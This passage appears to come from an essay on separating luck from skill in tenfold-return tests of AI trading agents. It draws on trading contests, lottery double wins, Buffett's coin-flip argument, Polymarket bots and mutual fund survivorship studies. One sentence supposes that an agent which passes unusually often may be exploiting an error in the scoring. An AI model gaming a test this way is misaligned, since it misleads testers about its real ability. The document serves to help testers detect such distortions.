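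Price jumps can also break the one-in-ten bound. If the price suddenly drops 10%, the exchange may be unable to close the position in time, and an agent with $100,000 and a leverage of 16 would owe $60,000. If the exchange or other traders absorb that debt, the effect is the same as a loan the agent never repays.

### Concentration as a substitute for leverage

Leverage and volatility enter the formula only as a product, so holding a volatile asset can give the same chance of a tenfold return as buying a less volatile one with borrowed money. A small cryptocurrency such as a memecoin (a coin based on a joke or an internet trend) might have an annual volatility of 400%. If an agent puts all its money into such a coin for three months, s is 2, the same as with a leverage of eight on the asset above, and the chance of touching a tenfold return is again about 6%. The agent needs no loan, pays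 no funding fees and cannot be liquidated, since the most it can lose is what it paid.

Diversification removes most of this chance. If the agent splits its money equally among four such coins whose prices move independently, and rebalances to keep the split equal, the portfolio's volatility halves and the chance falls to 0.6%. Coins tend to rise and fall together, which weakens the effect. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the chance is about 3.8%.

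Investors normally diversify because it reduces risk without reducing expected profit, but a tenfold test with a short deadline penalises them for it.

### How much an edge helps before a deadline

Browne's result also shows how much skill can raise the chance of a tenfold return. Investors often measure an edge by the Sharpe ratio, the expected annual return above the interest rate divided by the annual volatility. Ignoring interest, the best possible chance for an agent with a Sharpe ratio of θ and T years to trade is Φ(−1.28 + θ√T), which is 10% with no edge.

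| Sharpe ratio | Chance in three months | Chance in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 19% |
| 1 | 22% | 39% |
| 2 | 39% | 76% |

A Sharpe ratio of 2, sustained for years, would be an outstanding record for a professional trader. An agent that good would still fail a three-month test more than half the time, even if it chose its risks optimally.

The long-run ratio of the American stock market is roughly 0.4, so the row for 0.4 shows how a rising market can raise the rate of lucky passes. An agent relying only on the tendency of shares to rise could have a 19% chance of a tenfold return within a year by buying the right option on a share index. The earlier limit of 11%, for a market with a 10% expected return, applied to an agent that only held shares. Leverage and options multiply both the risk and the market's reward for bearing it, so a tester who doesn't want to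 count that reward as skill has to allow for more lucky passes.

### The 1987 futures championship

The best-known trading record of this kind comes from the 1987 World Cup Championship of Futures Trading, which ranked entrants by their percentage return on real money over the year. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, and traders deposit only a small part of its value as margin. Larry Williams, an American trader who had already written several books on the subject, reportedly turned $10,000 into more than $1.1 million. The most detailed account is Frank's interview *Huge Wins, Monumental Losses, Answering the Critics, and Always Trading*, which appeared in the contest organiser's own book. The organiser was a broker, Robbins Trading Company, and had a commercial interest in the story.

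Published figures for Williams's final balance differ slightly. Frank gives $1,114,607, while TraderPlanet gives $1,147,607. The book gives a return of 11,376%, which on $10,000 would leave about $1,147,600, so Frank's figure may be a misprint. On either figure, Williams finished with more than 110 times his stake, which is more than two tenfold returns in a row would produce.

| Date in 1987 | Balance |
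|---|---|
| Early January | $10,000 |
| 29 April | $872,000 |
| End of May | less than half the April figure |
| End of June | nearly $780,000 |
| End of August | over $1 million |
| September peak | $2,042,967 |
| 31 December | $1,114,607 or $1,147,607 |

*Balances from Frank, with TraderPlanet's alternative for the final figure.*

The stock market crashed in October, while Williams was on safari in Kenya and his staff were trading for him. They had bet on a fall in bond prices, but investors rushed from shares into bonds and prices jumped. One position of 400 contracts lost $638,000. According to the book, the account fell by $1.4 million in all, about two thirds of its peak value. A trading site's summary of a later interview, forex.in.rs' *Trader Strategy Secrets with Larry Williams*, puts the account's low point at about $750,000.

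The size of the positions explains these swings. Each contract covered bonds with a face value of $100,000, so 400 contracts covered $40 million, about 20 times the account at its peak. The $638,000 loss came from a price move of about 1.6% of face value. According to forex.in.rs, Williams risked nearly 30% of his money on many trades that year. Four straight losses of that size would leave an account with 24% of its money.

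Williams based his position sizes on Kelly's formula, which raised them quickly when he was winning. He correctly told Frank that the formula gives 16% of the account for a system that wins 40% of the time and gains 2.5 times as much on a win as it loses on a loss. For a system that wins 63% of the time, he said 55%, but the formula gives 48%. *Highlights from the book "Long Term Secrets to Short Term Trading"* (Gavin, 2022) summarises a later book in which Williams admits that he did not understand the formula at the time, no longer recommends it, and won partly by luck. Williams also called himself "way over-leveraged" in Frank's interview.

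### Was it skill or luck?

A trader with no edge has at most a 1-in-115 chance of finishing with 115 times the stake, and at most a 1-in-204 chance of ever reaching the September peak. These odds are long for one trader chosen in advance, but Williams became famous because he won. The number of people who competed against him is unclear. *Robbins World Cup Trading Championship Expands to Japan* (Patterson, 2017) reported about 100 traders in that year's contests, and the early fields may have been smaller. If 100 traders without an edge had each independently used the best strategy for reaching 115 times their stake, the chance that at least one succeeded would have been 58%.

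Most contestants evidently did not gamble like that. A forum thread, *The market is a controlled dynamic system*, reproduces the organiser's list of champions. From 1984 to 1999 the typical champion in the futures contest made a little over 200%, and only three of the 16 champions made ten times their money or more. If even 30 entrants had each had a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold return, a year without one would have been rare. Such returns are still unusual in a rival contest, the United States Investing Championship. A press release carried by Webull, *Harvard Cancer Researcher Sets Record in International Investing Competition*, describes a gain of 1,573.5% in the first nine months of 2025 as a record across all the contest's divisions.

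Some of the evidence for skill comes from outside the 1987 account. Williams told Frank that he had earlier turned a couple of $30,000 accounts into a quarter of a million dollars, over a longer period. In 1997 his daughter Michelle Williams won the same championship with a 1,000% return on $10,000, using his method. She placed the orders herself at first, and later had the broker follow her father's telephone recommendations. She traded one contract for every $10,000 in the account, a simpler rule than the one he had used to size positions in 1987.

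A trader with no edge has at most a 1-in-11 chance of making 1,000%. If these were the only two serious attempts with Williams's methods, the chance of both results by luck would be at most about 1 in 1,260. But Williams taught his methods widely, and several of his students entered the championship. Anyone estimating the odds would need to know how many people tried the methods and how many lost money. *The truth about money management*, an article on position sizing, claims that Williams himself made over $1 million from $50,000 in 1997. Frank's interview mentions only his daughter's account that year, so the claim may be a confused version of her win.

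Williams also managed clients' money in 1987, through Robbins and another firm. Those accounts would be the best check on his record because he traded them in the same year, presumably with less risk. Large gains in them would strongly suggest an edge, while heavy losses would make the contest account look like a lucky survivor. Championship results carry a standard warning that competitors may control other accounts with substantially different results.

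Critics went further and accused Williams of putting his winning trades in one account and his losing trades in another. If a trader takes opposite positions in two accounts, one will gain, and entering only that account in the contest hides the other's loss. According to Frank, the rumours led the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American futures regulator, to audit the results in 1988, and it found no improprieties. Williams also pointed out that his first ten trades of the year had lost money overall, which would be unlikely if he had rigged the contest. Multiple accounts still make contest results harder to judge. In 2002 one trader finished first and second with separate accounts, which made 608% and 304%. Patterson reports that by 2017 the organiser was averaging a second account into a trader's result.

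Williams probably had both an edge and a great deal of luck. A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1 has at most an 8% chance of multiplying a stake by 115 in a year, roughly ten times the chance of a trader with no edge. With a ratio of 2, the chance is about 35%. If five traders with a ratio of 1 and 95 with no edge all gambled for 115 times their money, a trader who succeeded would be skilled only about a third of the time. The real contestants were mostly more cautious, which improves the odds that Williams was skilled, but he took so much risk that he could have failed even with a large edge. His early success depended on eight winning trades in a row, which added more than $23,000 to a $10,000 account.

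A return spread over several contests is easier to interpret. The press release on Webull lists gains by Sean Ryan in all seven United States Investing Championships from 2019 to September 2025, ranging from 18% to 151%. Compounded, they multiply a starting sum by about 65, which is less than Williams achieved, but no single trade or year accounts for the total. Ryan's record also has a selection problem, because the release singles him out as the only person to have entered all seven contests and reported a profit.

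## Lottery winners and the effect of many parallel attempts

It is hard to say how lucky Larry Williams was in 1987, partly because it is unclear how many traders competed against him. Lotteries show the effect of many attempts more clearly, because skill plays no part in them and anyone can work out the odds that a ticket will win.

### The odds of winning a lottery twice

Evelyn Marie Adams won $3.9 million in the New Jersey lottery in October 1985 and about $1.4 million more in February 1986. Time reported that she had beaten odds of 17.3 trillion to 1. The more common figure is 1 in 17 trillion, which is roughly the chance of winning both draws with one ticket in each (about 1 in 3.2 million multiplied by 1 in 5.2 million).

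Diaconis and Mosteller (1989), in *Methods for Studying Coincidences*, used her case to illustrate their "law of truly large numbers", under which any outrageous thing is likely to happen in a large enough sample. They described 1 in 17 trillion as "the correct answer to a not very relevant question" (quoted in Singal 2004, *Coincidences*). That figure is the chance that one particular person who buys a single ticket for exactly two New Jersey lotteries wins both times.

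According to Time, Adams bought 60 tickets a week before her first win and 100 a week after it. At 100 a week, she bought about 1,700 tickets in the four months between her wins, which gave her about a 1 in 3,000 chance of winning again.

She was also one of millions of players, and a double win by any of them would have made the news. Stephen Samuels and George McCabe, statisticians at Purdue University, therefore calculated the chance that someone in the United States would win twice. The last two rows below show their results, as reported by Kolata (1990) in *The Law of Truly Large Numbers*.

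| Event | Chance |
|---|---|
| A named person buys one ticket in each of two draws and wins both | 1 in 17 trillion |
| A person who has just won buys 100 tickets a week for four months and wins again | about 1 in 3,000 |
| Somebody in the United States wins twice within four months | better than 1 in 30 |
| Somebody in the United States wins twice within seven years | better than 1 in 2 |

Lottery officials and newspapers still tend to quote the first kind of figure. In November 2025 PhillyVoice's *N.J. couple wins $3 million lottery prize* (2025) reported a couple's second big win of the year, whose odds officials put at 1 in 2 trillion. A month later Newser's *Couple's 2nd Lottery Win Defies 24-Trillion-to-1 Odds* (2025) described a British couple who won £1 million for the second time. Two such stories a month apart would be extremely unlikely if those were the odds of a double win happening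 to someone, somewhere.

### How many agents it takes to get a lucky pass

An agent is much more likely to pass a tenfold test by luck than a ticket is to win a lottery, so far fewer attempts are needed to produce a lucky pass. Suppose N agents with no edge try independently, and each has a 10% chance of passing, the most that the one-in-ten bound allows. The chance that they all fail is 0.9ᴺ, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9ᴺ, which is 52% for 7 agents, 90% for 22 and 99% for 44.

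A thousand such agents, each with a 10% chance of passing, would produce about 100 passes. If those 100 took the test again, about 10 would pass a second time, and about one of the 10 would pass a third time. An agent chosen in advance has a 1% chance of passing twice in a row, but the chance that none of the thousand does so is about 1 in 23,000.

| Passes in a row | Chance for one agent | Agents for a 50% chance of at least one success | For 90% | For 99% |
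|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 2 | 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

Running 44 agents with $100,000 each takes $4.4 million, and the operator makes no profit on average. That cost would discourage most people from running many agents just to get one that passes. But an operator who gives each agent $100 needs only $4,400, and simulated trading costs nothing beyond the computing. A tenfold return on a small or simulated account is therefore weaker evidence than the same return on $100,000, because the operator could easily have made many other attempts.

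The formula also assumes that the agents' results are independent. If a thousand agents all copy the same bet, they pass or fail together, and the chance of at least one pass is still 10%. The effective number of trials is the number of independent attempts that would carry as much information, which in this case is one. If the agents form ten groups of 100 and each group makes its own independent bet, the effective number is ten and the chance of at least one pass is 65%.

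### Sending opposite predictions to halves of a list

Agents can also bet against each other, which makes a lucky pass more likely than it would be with independent bets. An old mailing fraud works this way. A swindler writes to 6,400 people about a share, telling half of them that it will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. Whatever the share does, 3,200 people have received a correct prediction. The swindler drops the rest and splits the remaining group in the same way each week. After six weeks, 100 people have seen six correct predictions in a row, and the swindler offers to sell them the next one.

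The recipients have good reason to be impressed, since someone who guesses has only a 1 in 64 chance of being right six times in a row. They couldn't detect the trick from their own letters and would have to find some of the other 6,300 people on the list.

An operator could apply the same method to a tenfold test. Ten agents would each stake $100,000 on a fair game with ten equally likely outcomes, and each would pick a different outcome. Exactly one would finish with $1 million, and the other nine would lose everything. If the agents picked independently, at least one would pass only about 65% of the time. Williams was accused of a two-account version of this, with winning trades put in one account and losing trades in the other.

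The operator need not intend to deceive anyone. A developer might tell one agent to bet on rising prices and another to bet on falling prices, to see which approach does better. One will probably look good, and the developer may sincerely believe it has found a strategy that works.

### Buffett's coin-flipping contest

The investor Warren Buffett used similar reasoning about fund managers. Fortune's *The 1975 Buffett memo that saved WaPo's pension* (2013) quotes an early version, in which 1,000 "coin managers" flip coins and 31 of them have perfect records after five flips. He described a larger contest in a 1984 speech, which Columbia Business School published as *The Superinvestors of Graham-and-Doddsville*. In that version, 225 million Americans each bet a dollar on a coin flip, and the winners stake everything again the next morning. After 20 days, 215 people have each turned a dollar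 into just over $1 million.

That equals six tenfold returns in a row. If 225 million players have no edge, applying the one-in-ten bound six times means that at most 225 of them, on average, will win. Buffett's contest comes close to that maximum. He joked that the winners would start writing books about their technique, and that 225 million orangutans would have done just as well.

Buffett did not think luck explained every successful investor. If 40 of the 215 winning orangutans came from one zoo in Omaha, he said, people would want to know what the zookeeper was feeding them. He compared that zoo to the circle around Benjamin Graham, who taught investors to buy shares for less than the underlying business was worth. Buffett was one of four junior employees at Graham's firm in the mid-1950s. He could trace the later records of three of them, including himself, and all three did far better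 than the market. Walter Schloss's partnership multiplied its starting money by about 232 over 28 years, while the same money in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would have grown by a factor of just under 10.

Buffett also explained that a shared origin would mean nothing if 100 people had copied the calls of one persuasive coin flipper who happened to win, because they would count as a single case. He argued that Graham's followers were different because they held very different shares. He had also identified them as superior investors long before the speech, so he wasn't picking winners with hindsight.

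Buffett's argument has some gaps. He was one of the three himself, and he probably would not have been giving the speech if he had lost his clients' money. A full comparison would also need the results of everyone who took Graham's courses, since students who invested badly were less likely to stay in Buffett's circle. The investors held different shares, but they all looked for cheap ones, so a few good decades for cheap shares would have helped them all. Schloss's record is still hard to attribute to luck. He usually held shares in at least 100 companies, and in more than 800 over the years, so no single lucky bet could have produced it.

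### Shared origins among AI agents

Successful AI agents could share a language model, a prompt, a developer or a source of data. A shared trait needs explaining only if it is more common among successful agents than among unsuccessful ones. Suppose 60 of 100 successful agents run on the same model. If 60% of all the agents tested ran on that model, chance alone would produce about the same result.

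A model can also produce a disproportionate share of the winners because it takes more risk. Say 100 agents run on a bold model and pass 10% of the time, while 900 run on a cautious model and pass 0.1% of the time, and none of them has an edge. About 11 agents will pass, 10 of them on the bold model, so a tenth of the agents will produce over 90% of the winners without any skill. This problem doesn't arise with the orangutans, because they all take the same risk.

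Testers should therefore judge a model in a tenfold test by the share of its agents that passed. Luck alone can produce a pass rate of 10%, even if other models pass less often. A rate of 90% is far higher than luck could produce if the agents bet independently, but it could still happen by luck if nearly all of them made the same bet. Testers can check for this by comparing the agents' daily profits. Comparing their holdings is not enough, because one agent might own Bitcoin and another Ether, cryptocurrencies whose prices tend to move together. Repeating the test in other months would also help, because agents that have no edge and all make the same bet will fail at least nine times in ten.

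Even when a group wins more often than chance can explain, the cause may not be skill. In Ontario, people who worked in shops that sold lottery tickets won about 200 of the 5,713 prizes of C$50,000 or more recorded from 1999 to 2006. Based on their number and how much they played, they would have won roughly 60 by chance. Investigators later found that some of them had kept customers' winning tickets and claimed the prizes. An AI agent that passes unusually often might also have private information or a way to exploit an error in the scoring.

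Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* counted 14 bots among the 20 most profitable accounts on Polymarket, an exchange where people bet on events such as elections. *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, by Silverman, Popper and Patino, analysed every account active since the start of 2025 and classed the most frequent traders as bots, whether or not they used AI. These bots were only a small proportion of all accounts, so bots were heavily over-represented among the most profitable.

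Part of the reason could be that bots trade much more than people, which gives them more chances of large gains and large losses. Most of the bots lost money, but as a group they made $131 million. That is hard to explain by luck, because the gains and losses of thousands of traders with no edge would tend to cancel out. Joshua Della Vedova, a finance professor at the University of San Diego, found a likely cause. According to his abstract in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, automated traders predicted outcomes no better than a coin flip but made money by buying earlier and at better prices.

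### How failed attempts disappear

All of these checks, as well as statistical corrections for many attempts, require a count of the failures. Failures can be left out of that count in several ways.

Some attempts never become public. An operator might run 22 agents in private and announce only the one that passed. Outsiders cannot find out about the other 21, so the best protection is for the operator to name the agent and its deadline before the test begins.

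Other agents fail in public, but their results disappear from the rankings once their operators shut them down, as closed mutual funds can disappear from lists of fund returns. A tester can avoid this bias by listing every agent that was running on the first day and finding out what happened to each.

Restarts are harder to spot because no agent is missing. Suppose an agent loses its $100,000, and its operator adjusts the prompt, supplies another $100,000 and treats the new run as the real test. If the operator repeats this until the agent succeeds, and each run has a 10% chance, the agent needs ten runs on average, and the reported run is always a success. The nine failures cost an average of $900,000, which cancels the $900,000 profit from the successful run. A tester could expose the problem by adding up all the money the operator has put into the agent. Developers often have good reasons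 to restart an agent, such as a software fault, but looking for faults only after a loss biases the record in the same way.

Polymarket avoids some of these problems because it records trades on a blockchain, a public ledger from which nobody can remove a losing account. Silverman and colleagues could therefore count the losers, and they found that more than 100,000 accounts had lost at least $1,000, almost twice as many as had gained that much.

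With a complete record, researchers can also estimate how many winners were lucky. *Polymarket kullanıcılarının yüzde 67'si zararda*, a Turkish news report, describes a study by researchers at Yale and London Business School, who simulated each account's past trades at random 10,000 times. They found that 67% of accounts lost money and classed 3.5% as informed traders. Most of the remaining 29% or so were apparently what they called lucky winners, so luck would account for roughly nine in ten profitable accounts.

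Survivorship bias can still affect comparisons between one month and the next. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) found that traders who did well in one month were slightly more likely to do well later, but warned that this might reflect which accounts were in the sample rather than skill. For example, accounts that take large risks and lose may have no money left to trade with. The remaining big risk-takers are then mostly those who won, and a few more wins will make them look consistently good.

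The ledger also doesn't show who owns the accounts. Silverman and colleagues point out that one trader may control several accounts and even take opposite sides of the same bet. Ten accounts, nine empty and one with a tenfold gain, could belong to ten traders or to one person who made ten attempts.

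## Mutual funds and fifty years of separating luck from skill

In a mutual fund, a manager invests money pooled from many investors. Economists have tried to measure these managers' skill since the 1960s, and they have much better evidence than anyone studying trading contests or Polymarket accounts. They have monthly returns for thousands of funds over several decades, including most of the funds that closed. The early databases listed mainly surviving funds, so researchers first had to find out how much the missing ones affected the results.

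### How closed funds distort the record

Fund companies tend to close funds that do badly or merge them into better ones, and the bad records then drop out of many commercial databases. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) covers 2,071 American share funds from 1962 to 1995. Only 1,346 were still operating at the end, and those that had disappeared had trailed the survivors by about 4% a year.

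An average that covers only surviving funds is too high, and the error grows with the length of the sample. Carhart and colleagues measured it at 0.07% a year in one-year samples and about 1% a year in samples longer than 15 years. The error grows because a fund usually closes after several bad years. By the end of 1995, a bad return from that year had seldom closed a fund, but one from 1985 had had ten years to contribute to a closure.

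Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, avoided survivorship bias by tracking every fund that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged, they used the terms of the merger to calculate what its investors received. *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, by the fund company Dimensional, gives a more recent estimate of the bias. From 1991 to 2020, the median surviving fund trailed its benchmark by 0.84% a year, while the median of all funds, including those that did not survive, trailed by 1.44%.

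Survivorship bias can also make luck look repeatable, as Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues (1992) showed in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*. Suppose 1,000 bold funds each have an equal chance of beating or trailing the market by 20% each year, and 1,000 cautious funds have an equal chance of beating or trailing it by 2%. No manager has any skill. After two years, a researcher looks only at the funds that still exist and checks whether the first year's winners won again. The result depends on when funds close.

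| When a bold fund closes | Survivors' average yearly result | Second-year result of first-year winners | Second-year result of first-year losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After any losing year | +4.0% | +6.7% | 0% |
| After two losing years in a row | +2.9% | 0% | +6.7% |

*Results relative to the market. Cautious funds never close.*

If one bad year closes a bold fund, the only bold funds left are those that won twice, so winning appears to persist. If it takes two bad years, funds that lost and then won stay in the sample, so losers appear to recover. Brown and colleagues showed that the first effect could be strong enough to explain the persistence others had reported. But real closures follow a pattern more like the one in the last row, and Carhart and colleagues found that leaving out dead funds made persistence look weaker than it was.

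Even a complete database can mislead a researcher who averages the funds' records. In a simple example, 100 funds with no skill each beat or trail the market by 10% every year, and the 50 that trail in the first year close. Their records stay at −10%. In the second year, half of the remaining 50 beat the market again and average +10%, while the other half trail it and average zero. The mean of all 100 records is −2.5%, although no manager was worse than the market, because the closed funds had no later years in which good luck could offset the bad. The economist Juhani Linnainmaa called this reverse survivorship bias. According to a CFA Institute summary (2013), he estimated it at about 0.43% a year for real funds.

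Some failed funds never enter a database because fund companies often start several small funds with their own money and open only the successful ones to the public. The early returns of those funds then become part of the official record. This practice, known as incubation, is similar to running 22 AI agents in private and announcing only one that did well.

### Bill Miller's fifteen winning years

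Bill Miller managed Legg Mason Value Trust, an American share fund that beat the S&P 500 in every calendar year from 1991 to 2005. A manager with an even chance of beating the index each year would have a 1 in 32,768 chance of doing so 15 years in a row.

Leonard Mlodinow, a physicist, argued in *The Drunkard's Walk* (2008) that this figure gives the probability of the wrong event, much like the 1 in 17 trillion quoted for Evelyn Marie Adams's two lottery wins. Nobody had singled out Miller or the year 1991 in advance. Mlodinow estimated a roughly three in four chance that some manager would have a run of at least 15 years at some point in about four decades.

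| Event, if every manager has an even chance each year | Chance |
|---|---|
| One named manager wins in all 15 years from 1991 | 1 in 32,768 |
| At least one of 1,000 managers wins in all 15 of those years | 3% |
| At least one of 1,000 managers has a 15-year run within 40 years | 34% |
| At least one of 3,400 managers has a 15-year run within 40 years | 75% |

Coin flips give Mlodinow's answer of three in four only if about 3,400 managers all work for the full 40 years. The industry was much smaller than that for most of the period, so his figure is probably too high. With 1,000 managers the chance is one in three, which is still high enough to support his main point.

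The result also depends heavily on the odds assumed for each year. Fees make it harder to beat an index, and if a manager's chance is only 40% a year, a named manager's odds of a 15-year run fall to about 1 in 930,000. A group of 3,400 managers would have only about a 6% chance of producing one. But winning years tend to cluster, because a fund that favours one kind of share does well while that kind is in fashion. If a fund that won last year has a 60% chance of winning again without any skill, the named manager's odds rise to about 1 in 2,600.

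Miller called the streak an accident of the calendar, since it would have broken if the year had ended in a different month. The streak ended in 2006, and in 2008 his fund lost about 55% while the S&P 500 lost 37%. Counting winning years ignores the size of each win and loss and the risks taken, so economists generally measure skill another way.

### Alpha and exposure

A fund can beat the market without skill by holding riskier shares, or shares of a kind that happens to be doing well. Economists therefore split its return into exposure, which is what the market and known styles of investing would have paid, and alpha, which is whatever is left. A common version of the calculation is

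fund return − safe return = alpha + b × market + s × size + h × value + m × momentum + noise.

"Market" is the return on all shares minus the safe return on Treasury bills. "Size" is the return on small companies minus that on large ones, "value" is the return on cheap shares minus that on expensive ones, and "momentum" is the return on recent winners minus that on recent losers. A regression on the fund's monthly returns estimates alpha and the four multipliers. For example, if the market beats Treasury bills by 10% and a fund with a market multiplier of 1.2 beats them by 13%, the market accounts for 12 points (1.2 × 10%) and the alpha is 1%.

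A fund's alpha depends on which styles the formula includes. *Volatility and mutual fund manager skill* (Jordan and Riley, 2014) found that managers of funds with steady returns seemed to have significant skill under the four-part formula. This apparent skill vanished when the formula included a fifth part for the difference in returns between calm and volatile shares. An alpha can therefore be a reward for an exposure that the formula doesn't yet include.

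All investors together own the whole market, so if one of them beats it before costs, others must trail it by the same total amount. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) estimated the average alpha of actively managed American share funds from January 1984 to September 2006, using market, size and value factors and weighting the funds by their assets. Alpha averaged 0.13% a year before the funds' published expenses and −0.81% after them. Expenses of a little under 1% a year therefore made active management a slightly subfair game for the funds' investors.

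An average near zero could mean that no manager has skill, or that good managers offset bad ones. To find out which, researchers have to look at individual funds.

### Simulating funds that have no skill

In teaching notes on Fama and French's work, the economist John Cochrane points out that if returns vary by some amount from year to year, luck alone should make funds' averages over T years differ by that amount divided by √T. With a yearly variation of 20% and 25 years of data, that spread is about 4%. A wider spread means some funds really are better than others.

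Luck is harder to separate from skill in real funds because they have records of different lengths, take different risks and sometimes have extreme months. Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2006), in *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?*, handled this with a bootstrap, a method that builds artificial histories by drawing at random from real ones. They concluded that a "sizable minority" of managers picked shares well enough to more than cover their costs, and that these managers continued to do well. Fama and French later used their own bootstrap and found far less skill.

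1. Estimate each fund's alpha from its actual returns.
2. Subtract that alpha from every month of the fund's record. The fund keeps its ups and downs, but its alpha is now exactly zero.
3. Draw 273 months at random from the 273 months in the sample, putting each one back after drawing it. Some months appear several times and others not at all. Every fund gets the same months.
4. Estimate all the alphas again from this artificial history. Any fund that now looks good has been lucky.
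5. Repeat the last two steps 10,000 times, and compare the luckiest simulated funds with the best real ones.

The comparison uses each fund's t-statistic, which is its estimated alpha divided by the standard error, the typical size of the error in that estimate. An alpha of 5% with a standard error of 5% gives a t of 1, which is weak evidence of skill, while the same alpha with a standard error of 2% gives a t of 2.5. Ranking funds by t instead of alpha keeps funds with short, volatile records from filling the top places.

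| Position among 3,156 funds | Average t with no skill | Real t after expenses | Real t before expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than 5% of funds | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| Better than 50% | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| Better than 90% | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| Better than 95% | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| Better than 99% | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

*From Fama and French, using market, size and value.*

After expenses, nearly all the real funds did worse than funds at the same rank in simulations where every manager just covers costs. Funds around the 90th percentile had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year over their time in the sample, yet more than 90% of the simulations produced a higher figure at that rank by luck alone.

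Only about the top 3% of funds matched the simulations, and Fama and French estimated that their true alpha as a group was about zero. Some of the funds' managers probably had skill, but others had equally good records through luck and cancelled out the benefit for anyone who bought the whole group. That investor could expect to do about as well with a cheap index fund.

Before expenses, both ends of the real distribution were more extreme than luck would produce, so some managers were good and some were bad. To measure how good the good ones were, Fama and French added random true alphas to the simulated funds and adjusted the spread of those alphas until the results resembled the real ones. A standard deviation of about 1.25% a year fitted best. On that estimate, about one manager in six adds more than 1.25% a year before expenses, and about one in 40 adds more than 2.5%. Among the larger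 funds, the good managers were closer to average.

### Why the two bootstraps disagreed

Kosowski and colleagues found that the real funds at the 95th percentile beat more than 99% of their simulations, even after expenses. Their results differ from Fama and French's partly because they reshuffled the months separately for each fund, while Fama and French used the same reshuffled months for every fund.

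Separate reshuffling treats the funds' luck as independent. But many funds hold similar shares, and if those shares have a good decade for a reason the benchmark misses, the funds all look skilled at once. The effective number of trials is then much smaller than the number of funds, and a large number of winners is less surprising than it seems. Kosowski and colleagues also required five years of returns, which excluded funds that had failed early. When Fama and French applied their own method to the same period, 1975 to 2002, the real funds at the 95th percentile beat only 82% of the simulations. The figure fell to 68% when they also included funds with short records.

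The results also depended on the period studied. Even with the stricter method, the top funds looked better in 1975–2002 than in 1984–2006. Alpha Architect's *Can mutual fund stars still pick stocks?* describes a replication that got similar results to Kosowski and colleagues for the original years but found no evidence of enough skill to cover costs from 2003 to 2017. Skilled managers may have moved to hedge funds, or the competition may have improved. Fama and French also suspect errors in the older data. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) tried both methods on British share funds in *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance* and found that, with either method, the average manager failed to beat the benchmark after fees.

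None of this established which method was more accurate, since nobody knows which real managers are skilled. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, avoided this problem by building artificial sets of funds in which they knew which funds were skilled. They started with real returns, set most alphas to zero, gave a few funds a positive alpha and ran both bootstraps.

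Harvey and Liu found that the method of Kosowski and colleagues produced too many false positives. When no funds were skilled, a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate had a rate of 8.5% to 23.2%, depending on the rank examined. In a larger sample covering 1984 to 2018, the rate reached about 40% for a test meant to have a 10% rate.

Fama and French's method had the opposite fault of low power, meaning it was unlikely to detect skill that existed. In Harvey and Liu's simulations, 5% of the funds were skilled, with alphas averaging about 4.5% a year. Given five years of data, the test detected that skilled funds existed at most 15% of the time, compared with the 10% false alarm rate it was set to allow.

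Funds with short records caused the problem. If a fund has existed for only 23 months, a random draw of months from the whole period may include just 11 of them. Estimates from so little data are often far too high, so the simulated lucky funds did better than real skilled funds could. Harvey and Liu suggest using only funds with at least five years of returns, or discarding implausible values from the simulations. With these corrections, they found more skill among real funds than Fama and French did, but less than Kosowski and colleagues did.

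Even the corrected test was weak, and requiring complete five-year records raised its power only to about 22%. Unskilled funds so outnumbered skilled ones that the luckiest of them usually had a very high estimated alpha. Among the artificial funds, the highest estimated alpha averaged 11% a year for the seven or so skilled funds and nearly 14% for the 133 unskilled ones.

Low statistical power weakens Fama and French's claim that very few managers can cover their costs. It doesn't affect their finding that investors as a group lose roughly what the funds charge, because that finding is a simple average.

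### How many of the winners were lucky?

Both bootstraps mainly test whether skilled funds exist. In 2010, Laurent Barras, Olivier Scaillet and Russ Wermers tried to count the skilled funds using the false discovery rate, which is the share of apparent successes that are due to luck.

Their method uses each fund's p-value, which is the chance that luck alone would move its alpha at least as far from zero as the researchers observed. If a fund has no alpha, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 funds have p-values above 0.6. About 40% of the zero-alpha funds should be in that range, so there must be about 750 zero-alpha funds. Count a fund as a winner if its alpha is positive and its p-value is below 0.2. About 10% of the 750, or 75 funds, would be winners by luck. If there are 81 winners, only about six have skill.

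Barras and colleagues reached much the same proportions for American share funds. They estimated that 75% of funds had zero alpha after expenses, 24.4% had negative alpha and 0.6% positive, according to Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*.

The method's weak point is its assumption that a high p-value indicates a fund with no alpha. The average standard error in Fama and French's sample was about 3.4% a year. With an error of that size, a fund with a true alpha of 2% typically has a t of about 0.6 and a p-value of about 0.56, which looks like luck. In simulations based on real data, Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou found that the method misclassified 65% of funds with alphas of plus or minus 2% as having none. The 75% therefore includes many funds whose alphas are too hard to measure. Since the method misclassifies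 bad managers as well as good ones, this doesn't imply that most funds were better than they looked.

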